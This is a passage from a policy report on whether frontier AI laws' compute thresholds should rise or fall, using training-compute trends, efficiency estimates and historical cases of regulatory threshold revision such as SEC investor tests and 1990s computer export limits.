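| More than $500 million in revenue | Covered, because of its grocery sales | Exempt | The dollar figure |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Exempt, unless the pass mark is so old that ordinary models reach it | Covered, if someone tests the model | The questions, the pass mark and the testing methods |
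| Number of users | Covered, if enough customers use the model | Exempt, if it has few customers | The user count |
| Designation | Exempt, unless officials choose it | Covered, once officials notice it | The criteria, and the list of models |

A dollar threshold would probably last longer than a compute threshold, perhaps by months or a few years, depending on how fast research budgets grow. A legislature could update it without much technical help. Tests would need updating far more often, possibly with every generation of models, and California's yearly review would be too slow. A legislature that chose tests could write a lasting description of the danger into the statute, but it would have to let a regulator choose the questions and the pass mark. It would then rely on the regulator even more than the EU does, because the regulator would revise the test itself as well as decide when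 to change a number.

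## Should the thresholds rise or fall?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. If lawmakers want to cover the leading developers, the threshold must rise as training runs get bigger. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it must fall, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

Officials would face the same choice with another measure. Under a law based on test results, for example, they would still have to decide whether to keep the pass mark at one level of ability or raise it as the best models improve.

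### How fast the largest runs are growing

The most widely used figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute. Its *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, based on the top five models, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold.

That is an average over six years, and growth since 2023 may have been slower. The largest run of 2023, Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, so fivefold growth a year would bring the largest run to about 6 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts the biggest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27. Undisclosed runs may be larger, but the public estimates are well below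 the trend.

One explanation is that companies have found other uses for their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. The same source lists a prediction that GPT-6 would reverse this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find efficient methods before they commit to a long pretraining run.

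Growth in training compute could slow further. The largest runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added more chips to compensate. The leading developers have also been adding chips faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI expects that once they control a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

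### How many models the fixed numbers cover

Epoch AI estimates that 33 models had taken at least 10^25 operations to train by mid-2025. It puts two above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the compute, Epoch AI often infers it from test scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models had also reached 10^25, so the total may have been over 50.

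The count roughly fits the forecast that Kumar and Manning made in April 2025. They estimated that 23 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24, and predicted 45 by the end of 2025 (90% range 32 to 64). The count of 33 by mid-2025 is close to that path. For 10^26 they predicted seven models by the end of 2025 (range 3 to 11), so two by mid-2025 looks slightly slow. The list ends too early to check their forecasts for later years.

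A month later Epoch AI published its own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projects the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then distributes other models below it in proportions drawn from the years since 2010. It expects more models above 10^26 than Kumar and Manning do:

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
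|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| End of 2029 | No forecast | Over 200 |

Epoch AI's other scenarios for the end of 2029 range from about 60 models, if investment levels off, to about 500, if investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. But even in the lowest scenario, a fixed 10^26 threshold would cover dozens of models by 2030.

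Training runs at the EU threshold are becoming routine. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice that threshold. Lee (2025) estimates one site's monthly capacity in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

The number of models a law covers will differ from these counts. The AI Act applies only to general-purpose models on the EU market, which excludes some models on the list. It may also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, and the forecasts leave those out.

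### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Estimates of efficiency gains vary much more. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave his best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. His estimate includes post-training. A widely cited 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote found a fall of about threefold a year, but it looked at pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5-fold by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

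The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For several scores on a general index of ability, the paper measures how fast the least compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. The author concedes that leaving out closed models with unknown compute is a weakness, but one more likely to make the estimate too low.

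MIRI's method measures how quickly other developers can catch up with an existing ability, which is the rate that matters for a threshold tied to danger. But it fits each line to a handful of models, and Ho notes that this approach has sometimes produced absurd results, such as a rate of 30,000-fold a year.

Ho gives two reasons why the usual figures may be misleading. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models, so developers who are catching up may depend on the leaders. Efficiency gains also seem to be larger in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the design behind today's language models needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in very small runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times bigger. If that pattern holds, a developer with a small run gains less from new methods than the usual figures imply, and a threshold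 that followed those figures would fall too far.

### Three years of updates

Suppose 10^26 is the right threshold today for both purposes. Each year, lawmakers would multiply it by the growth in the size of training runs to keep covering the same leaders, or divide it by the gain in efficiency to keep covering the same ability.

| Purpose | Yearly change | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
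| Cover the same leaders | Runs grow 5-fold (Epoch AI's trend) | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Cover the same leaders | Runs grow 2.5-fold (as fast as chip sales) | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Cover the same ability | Compute needed falls 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Cover the same ability | Compute needed falls 3-fold (the 2024 paper) | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Cover the same ability | Compute needed falls 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^23 |
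| Cover the same ability | Compute needed falls 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^20 |

With Epoch AI's central figures, the two thresholds end up 125,000 times apart. Even with the slowest rates in the table, they end up 125 times apart. If lawmakers left the threshold at 10^26, it would be too low for a law meant to cover the leading developers and too high for one meant to cover dangerous models.

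The size of the largest run is a fact that a regulator can ask for, but the efficiency figure is a guess, and plausible guesses put the lower threshold anywhere within a 10,000-fold range.

A threshold of 10^23 would also cover a lot of ordinary work. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university labs could afford. In May 2025 Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and the number must be much higher by now.

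A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, so it soon stops covering models with a given ability. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run's compute, and today's largest run produces the first model with a dangerous ability. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for that ability falls tenfold, then after a year a developer could build a model with that ability using a fiftieth of the compute of the largest run by then. The compute needed would fall below the threshold after about seven months, or about ten months if it fell threefold a year.

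### Leaders first, everyone else later

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects of cheaper training. The access effect lowers the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance that a given investment buys, so the biggest spenders reach abilities that nobody has had before.

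They express this as p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations at current chip prices, and current training methods, f_a, turn those operations into performance, p. Chips and methods both improve, so p rises each year for the same i. Epoch AI estimates that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and methods need a tenth as much computing for the same performance. At those rates, an ability that costs $70 million today would cost about $4.7 million in a year and $315,000 in two.

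The table below shows three developers whose training runs stay the same size while training methods become ten times as efficient each year. Each cell gives the number of operations it would have taken to train the developer's newest model with 2026 methods.

| Size of training run | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^28 | 10^29 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
| 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |

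Suppose models first give expert-level help with making a pathogen more transmissible at 10^27. The largest developer's model can do this in 2026, the middle one's in 2027 and the smallest one's in 2028. By then the largest developer is two steps further on and may have run into dangers nobody has seen before.

A law that covers only the leading developers therefore covers each new danger when it first appears, but not as it spreads to other developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to prepare.

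Several factors affect how long leading developers stay ahead. They have raised their spending faster than others, which lengthens their lead. Publishing a model's weights ends that lead, because other people can then use the model's abilities without training anything. Some abilities also have a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a richer developer gains little from improving it. If models' ability to help with a particular weapon has a similar ceiling, other developers' models will eventually be as good at it as the leaders'.

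### The case for letting them rise

People who want the thresholds to rise can argue that old dangers become easier to manage. The developer of the strongest model can use it to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do, and companies can then fix them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

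Some evidence suggests that ordinary people are not yet worse off. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports polls of American adults in June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in cyber incidents after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, people don't always know they have been attacked, and a poll about everyday incidents doesn't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe.

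The regulator's workload is a stronger argument. If the Commission's 36-person unit had to examine the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 by the end of 2028, each employee would have four or five. Time spent on routine files leaves less for the few models that might do something new. Epoch AI concludes that governments with a fixed threshold will need either to hire more staff or to adjust the threshold over time.

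Raising the threshold also fits the California legislature's stated aims. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that legislation should track the frontier and alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced" systems, without burdening smaller companies. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would move the law away from the frontier and burden smaller companies.

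### The case for making them fall

A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after other models overtake it, and may become more dangerous as more people gain access to it. Pilz and colleagues accept that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a better model cannot provide a defence. Vaccinating a population, for example, takes longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can do in days.

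SB 53 partly supports the point, since its findings state that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. Although its definitions of who must comply follow the frontier, the law defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It exempts information that people can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model, SB 53's term for a general-purpose model. A developer above the threshold therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that an older or freely available one gives the same help.

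There also seems to be little time to prepare defences before open models catch up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, carried out cyberattacks about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI had little trouble with safeguards on the open models it tested. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months on cyber skills in October and an average gap of four months on general ability earlier in the year.

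Under the central growth estimates, a relative threshold would keep covering an ability for about that many months. It could therefore stop covering the ability just as an open model made it freely available.

Models that trail the leaders can already do harmful work cheaply. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The study did not measure how often attackers do this. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, replies to Delangue that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

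### Lowering the number over time

*The Closing Window* takes the argument furthest. It holds that governments must lower the threshold once a developer can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. They would then also have to monitor smaller clusters of chips, and at some point the approach would stop working, for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

An Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 operations. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would come within reach of one such chip in about four years. At twofold a year, it would take more than thirteen. Both figures are rough and assume that efficiency gains carry over fully to very small runs, which the experiments Ho describes give some reason to doubt.

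A falling threshold is therefore a temporary measure. It would still be useful if it gave governments several years to prepare, but they would then need another way to control the danger. They would also have to lower the threshold based on an uncertain estimate, and each cut would extend the law to developers who pose no risk.

Lawmakers could avoid some of this burden by placing lighter duties on developers of models in the lower range. Kumar and Manning suggest making requirements more proportionate for less risky models and giving the regulator more staff. A law might require full safety frameworks only near the frontier, but incident reports from any developer whose model exceeds a much lower threshold. The frontier threshold could then rise while the reporting threshold stayed the same or fell. Lawmakers could also set a low threshold only where the danger is greatest, as Biden's 2023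 order did for models trained mainly on biological data.

### Compute spent at use

Computing after training makes "the same ability" harder to define, because a finished model can do more when its user pays for it to run longer. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, to try to break into a simulated company network. It counted how many of the attack's 32 steps each model had completed as it used up those tokens. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

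Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can match one trained with 10^26 if it runs ten times as long. For users who can afford the longer run, a threshold would have to be set at 2 × 10^25 to cover that ability. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so more users can afford the longer run each year. A threshold tied to danger would then have to fall faster than gains in training efficiency alone would require.

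This is only partly a reason to lower the thresholds. Anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once still needs a lot of chips, and a cloud provider can see that. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments monitor large-scale deployments. A separate threshold for the compute used to run models might catch harmful large-scale use of a small model without bringing every small training run under the law.

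### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be about harm from models well behind the leading ones. The case for letting thresholds rise gets stronger if serious incidents stay rare even as open models keep catching up with earlier leaders. It gets much weaker if investigators trace a major attack to a model two years behind the leading ones.

California's reporting system will not collect much of this evidence. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but SB 53's definition of those incidents covers only frontier models, and reporting any others is voluntary. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring incident reports for smaller models too, without moving the threshold.

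Waiting for incidents won't work for the rarest and worst harms, because the first incident could be a catastrophe, but tests can help. An institute such as AISI could take models that were at the frontier two or three years ago, improve them with current post-training methods, let them run for longer, and see whether they reach a dangerous level in biology as well as in cyberattacks. It could also train small models with the latest methods to see how much of the measured efficiency gain remains at 10^23 or 10^24 operations. Ho calls for experiments at larger scales that also account for better data and post-training.

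Whether the thresholds should rise or fall may depend on the danger. For cyberattacks, it depends on whether defenders can fix most flaws in the four to seven months before open models catch up. Preparing defenses against biological weapons may take years, so a threshold that stops covering an ability after seven months would be too high for them, even if it worked well for software.

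## Do revisions come late?

Thresholds need to be revised in time, whether they should rise or fall. Frontier AI laws are too new to have much of a record of revisions, apart from the EU's compute threshold, which the Commission has not changed. Older laws do have a record, and together they have used every updating method now proposed for AI.

The table below compares six of their thresholds. "Value lost" is how much of a monetary threshold's value inflation had eroded by the end of its longest period without a change.

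| Threshold | Who updates it | Starting figure | Longest spell unrevised | Value lost | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accredited-investor test (net worth) | A regulator, which must review it every four years | $1 million, 1982 | 43 years by 2025 | 67% by 2022 | $1 million |
| US qualified-client test (net worth) | A regulator, which must adjust it for inflation every five years | $2 million, 2011 | 5 years | About 19% | $2.7 million |
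| US merger notification, before 2000 | Congress | $15 million, 1976 | 24 years | About 67% | Replaced |
| US merger notification, since 2000 | A yearly formula, from 2005 | $50 million, 2000 | 1 year under the formula | A few per cent | $133.9 million |
| US cash-report limit | The Treasury or Congress | $10,000, 1970 | 56 years | About 87% | $10,000 |
| EU large-company limit (balance sheet) | The Commission, by delegated act | €20 million, 2013 | 10 years | About 19% | €25 million |
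| US export limit on computers | The president, after notice to Congress | 195 million operations a second, 1993 | 4 years | Not a sum of money | Different measure since 2006 |

The table probably contains too many neglected thresholds, because people mostly write about an old number when it has caused trouble. It therefore can't show how often revisions come late. A long period without revision also doesn't prove that a revision is overdue. The table is more useful for comparing thresholds that differ mainly in how officials update them.

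### Two investor tests from the same law

The best comparison comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of American financial regulation. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) different instructions for two tests of whether an investor is rich enough to do without certain protections.

The accredited-investor test determines who may freely buy into private offerings, in which companies sell shares or other securities without registering them with the SEC. Since 1982 a person has qualified with a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years. Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to review the definition at least every four years. The SEC can change the dollar figures itself, which gives it more power over its thresholds than the California Department of Technology has.

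The SEC did its reviews on time. Its staff's 2015 recommendations included indexing the dollar figures to inflation from then on, but the SEC did not do so. The 2019 review was part of a wider consultation on private offerings, according to a press release from the SEC (2023). In 2020 the SEC let people qualify by holding certain professional licences but kept the dollar figures, partly because higher figures would shrink the pool of investors, which could make it harder for companies to raise money in less wealthy regions. The 2023 review examined the test in detail but made no recommendations, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney's *SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition* (2023).

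Meanwhile, the share of households that qualified under the accredited investor test rose from 1.8% (about 1.5 million) in 1983 to 18.5% (24.3 million) in 2022, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). If the thresholds had followed inflation, the SEC estimates that they would have been a net worth of $3,037,840 or an income of $607,568 in 2022, as reported in the Securities Law Blog's *SEC Issues Staff Report On Accredited Investor Definition* (2024).

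Inflation explains most, but not all, of the growth in the number of qualifying households. The SEC also added a joint income test for couples in 1988, and many households have become richer in real terms. Cooley PubCo (2023), another legal blog, reports that 8.5 million households would have qualified in 2022 if the dollar amounts had been adjusted for inflation. The unrevised amounts therefore account for almost 16 million of the 24.3 million that did qualify. If the amounts stay the same, about 30% of households will qualify by 2032.

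It is less clear that the test has stopped working. Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,392 Americans for *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, a paper by SEC staff and a data analyst. Accredited investors did better than other people on financial literacy, numeracy and knowledge of mutual funds, and only 4.3% of accredited investors reported owning private securities. But the survey compared everyone who passes the test with everyone who fails it, so it doesn't show whether someone with $1.1 million is as well placed to take the risks of private securities as someone with $3 million.

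The qualified-client test determines which clients a registered investment adviser may charge a performance fee, usually a share of the profits. Here Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to adjust the dollar figures for inflation every five years, rounding to the nearest $100,000. The SEC has issued an order each time one was due:

| Year of order | Assets the adviser manages for the client | Client's net worth |
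|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 2016 | $1 million | $2.1 million |
| 2021 | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 2026 | $1.4 million | $2.7 million |

The SEC's latest order adjusts the "qualified client" thresholds for inflation from 2021 to the end of 2025 and took effect on 29 June 2026, according to *SEC Raises "Qualified Client" Thresholds Under Rule 205-3* (Russ, 2026). In 2011, the qualified client threshold for assets under management and the net worth threshold for accredited investors were both $1 million. The qualified client threshold had risen to $1.4 million by 2026, while the accredited investor threshold was still $1 million when Carman and colleagues described it in June 2025.

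The SEC had the same staff and inflation data for both tests, so the difference in its instructions probably explains much of the difference in results. But the tests also differed in other ways. The SEC had updated the qualified-client figures in 1998, so they needed little correction. By 2011 the accredited-investor figures were almost thirty years old, and correcting them would have excluded millions of households that already qualified. Companies that raise money privately would have lost potential investors, while a higher performance-fee threshold costs advisers comparatively little.

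California's yearly review of SB 53 looks more like the accredited-investor test, so the state's Department of Technology will probably deliver its reports on time, but the threshold may still not change.

The formula also lets the thresholds fall behind inflation between adjustments. By the time the SEC raised the net worth figure from $2.2 million to $2.7 million, the old figure had lost almost a fifth of its value. Rounding can also delay a change, as it did for managed assets in 2016.

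### The merger threshold before and after indexing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US government and wait before they complete it. Congress set the main threshold at $15 million and left it there for 24 years. Consumer prices roughly tripled in that time, so the law covered smaller and smaller deals in real terms.

In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and required yearly adjustments from 2005, based on changes in gross national product, a measure of national income close to GDP. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, makes these adjustments. Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) lists thresholds of $126.4 million for 2025 and $133.9 million for 2026. The FTC announced the 2026 figure on 14 January, and it took effect on 17 February.

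The threshold usually rises, but it can fall after a recession, as Foley's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million* (2026) notes.

Congress reset the figure and indexed it in the same law, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. But the long delay ended once the figure was indexed. Under every administration since 2005, the FTC has updated the figure without needing a new decision from Congress.

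The case also gives some support to people who trust legislatures, because Congress eventually raised the threshold by more than past inflation. It raised the Dodd-Frank bank threshold sooner, after eight years. But the first threshold was still outdated for most of the 24 years before Congress changed it.

Regular updates keep a threshold current only by the measure its formula uses, and this index has raised the threshold more than consumer prices would have. Consumer prices have risen a little over 80% since 2001, which would have raised the original $50 million to about $91 million. A $110 million merger today would need notification under a price index but doesn't under this one.

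### The cash-report limit

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, to help investigators trace money laundering. Regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 set this limit in the early 1970s. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) estimates that prices have risen almost eightfold since then, so a limit adjusted for inflation would now be nearly $80,000.

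Either the Treasury or Congress could raise it. Congress told the Treasury to review the limit in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, and there have been several attempts since to get it changed:

- In October 2025 Senator Tim Scott, Senator John Kennedy and seven others introduced the Streamline Act, which would raise the limit to $30,000 and require an inflation adjustment every five years, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025).
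- In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. It was "deeply disappointed" that FinCEN's proposed overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes left the limit alone.
- In July lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it. Gacki said senior Treasury officials might take steps to do so, as reported by Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*.

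Even $30,000 would restore less than 40% of the limit's original value.

Some of the delay may be deliberate. Investigators use the reports as leads, and inflation has given them more reports without anyone voting for a stricter rule. Banks bear most of the cost, so an official who wants to see more cash transactions has no reason to call the threshold out of date.

People who want frontier AI laws to cover more developers could be content to leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged for the same reason. Since officials may keep a threshold on purpose, anyone looking for late revisions has to find out whether they chose to keep it or neglected to update it.

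### A delegated act that the Commission did adopt

The EU's Accounting Directive of 2013 sorts companies by size, and larger ones must publish more. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three limits on its balance sheet, turnover and number of employees. The Commission must review the two monetary limits at least every five years to account for inflation, and it can change them by delegated act.

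The Commission first did so in 2023, when it raised the limits by 25% because of high inflation in 2021 and 2022 (Linklaters, *EU Commission amends Accounting Directive to adjust the size criteria*). For large companies, the balance-sheet limit rose from €20 million to €25 million and the turnover limit from €40 million to €50 million (Arthur Cox, *Proposed increases to size thresholds impact CSRD scope*, 2023, describing the draft). A company with 200 employees, a balance sheet of €22 million and a turnover of €45 million was large under the old limits but not under the new ones.

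The procedure was quick, taking a little over three months from draft to entry into force. The Commission published its draft in September 2023 and adopted the act on 17 October. Parltrack's *Adjustments of the size criteria for micro, small, medium-sized and large undertakings* records a motion in the European Parliament to object, which failed in December. The act entered into force on 24 December. Because it amended a directive, member states had until 24 December 2024 to put it into national law, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2023/2775* (2023). The AI Act is a regulation, so a new compute threshold would apply directly, without that extra year.

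The three-month turnaround supports the view that regulators can act fast, but the limits had stood for ten years before the Commission changed them. The wait probably did little harm for most of that time, since inflation was low until 2021. The case for revision was also easy to make, because the directive required the Commission to correct for inflation and official statistics gave the amount. The AI Act requires it to follow the state of the art, which has no official index.

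### Export limits on computers

All these thresholds are sums of money, and prices rise slowly. At 3% inflation, a fixed sum takes about 23 years to lose half its value. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a fixed compute threshold falls by half relative to the largest run in about five months. Adjusting every five years is frequent enough for an investor test, but at that growth rate it would leave a compute threshold about 3,000 times too low for a law meant to track the leading developers.

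American export controls offer a closer parallel, because their threshold was also based on computing operations. Companies need a licence to export powerful computers to some countries, since they can help to design weapons and break codes. In the 1990s the government defined "powerful" by a formula called composite theoretical performance, which estimated a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Training compute is a total rather than a speed, but regulators had a similar problem because their threshold was a fixed number while computers kept improving.

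These were the successive limits. From 1996 they are the ones for about fifty countries of concern, including China, Russia and India:

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Time since last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 23 months |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 42 months |
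| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 months |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year. That is slower than the recent growth of training runs but close to the current growth in AI chip sales.

The early limits became outdated. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a 2003 report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2001 ran at between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 military limit, an exporter would have needed a licence to send many of these computers to a Chinese or Russian military buyer.

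#### What Congress required

The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widely available to control by 1997. The number of export licences the government approved for powerful computers then fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to *Changes in Controls Applied to the Export of High Performance Computers* (Johnson, 1998). Johnson was an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office. In about twenty months, China bought 77 such computers without an individual licence. Some machines also went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

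Congress responded in November 1997 with a section of the annual defence act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern, and several government departments then had ten days to object and require a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report that covered three things:

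- how far other countries already sold computers between the old level and the new one;
- every militarily significant use of computers at the new level;
- the effect of those uses on national security.

The new level then took effect only after a waiting period, which was 180 days until October 2000 and 60 days after that. Congress did not have to approve the level, but it could pass a law during that period to block it.

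The 180-day wait mattered because, at 2.4-fold growth a year, the limit a regulator needed would rise by about half in that time. President Clinton reported the increase to 6,500 MTOPS on 26 July 1999 (Federal Register, 1999), so it took effect in late January 2000. On 1 February he announced that 12,500 would replace it. That figure took effect in August, and about two weeks later he reported a further increase to 28,000. The 28,000 level for advance notice started on 26 February 2001 and lasted 22 days. Congress had shortened the wait in the meantime, so the next level took effect on 20 March, according to a Commerce Department summary, *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*.

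#### The watchdog's criticism

Between 1998 and 2002 the GAO repeatedly found that presidents had raised the limit without doing the analysis. In 1998 testimony, Johnson said that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence for its claim that the computers were uncontrollable and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. Johnson (2000) added in *Export Controls* that officials justified increases by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term in law or regulation. In March 2001 the GAO also judged the increase to 85,000 MTOPS inadequately justified, and its *Export Controls* (2001) urged a comprehensive study.

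GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gave the increase to 190,000 MTOPS the harshest review. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for a higher limit in August 2001. President Bush's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which approached 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies. The GAO contacted them and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, industry had made its case informally. Computers at or below the new limit could also meet 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs.

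The State Department accepted that the report had gaps, but said they didn't change the main point, which was that buyers could get the same power by linking smaller computers. The GAO had itself already reported, in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), that people had built clusters of uncontrolled machines that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. However, a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful computer, and the GAO noted that clusters were hard to run.

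Some revisions were late, since the 1996 limit came to cover ordinary computers. The 2002 revision was early, because it removed controls on machines that hardly anyone yet sold. A president who could change the limit quickly did so five times in 30 months, and Congress could not make the executive branch produce the analysis that was supposed to come first. Congress could have addressed this by keeping a new limit from taking effect until the GAO confirmed that the president's report covered all three points. A frontier AI law could have the same weakness if it lets a regulator move the threshold after sending the legislature a report.

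#### Changing the measure

Replacing MTOPS took far longer than raising the limit. The Stanford study described it as a poor benchmark in 1995. By December 2000, government experts and industry representatives had told the GAO that it was outdated and invalid, partly because it ignored clusters and did not accurately rate new processor designs. Experts proposed alternatives, such as counting processors or including memory speed, but these were hard to define or required manufacturers to share more confidential data. Commerce told the GAO in 2002 that it would need a new statute to replace the measure.

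The limit then stayed at 190,000 for four years. The Defense and Energy departments reviewed the options in 2004. In April 2005, the US proposed a new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, and the group agreed in December. The president reported to Congress in February 2006, and the new rule took effect on 24 April, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

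The old formula counted simple, low-precision operations that cheap processors do well. It could therefore overstate a computer's power for scientific work by up to a factor of two, and it treated ordinary machines much like specialised supercomputers. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision floating-point operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit demanding military work. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations a second.

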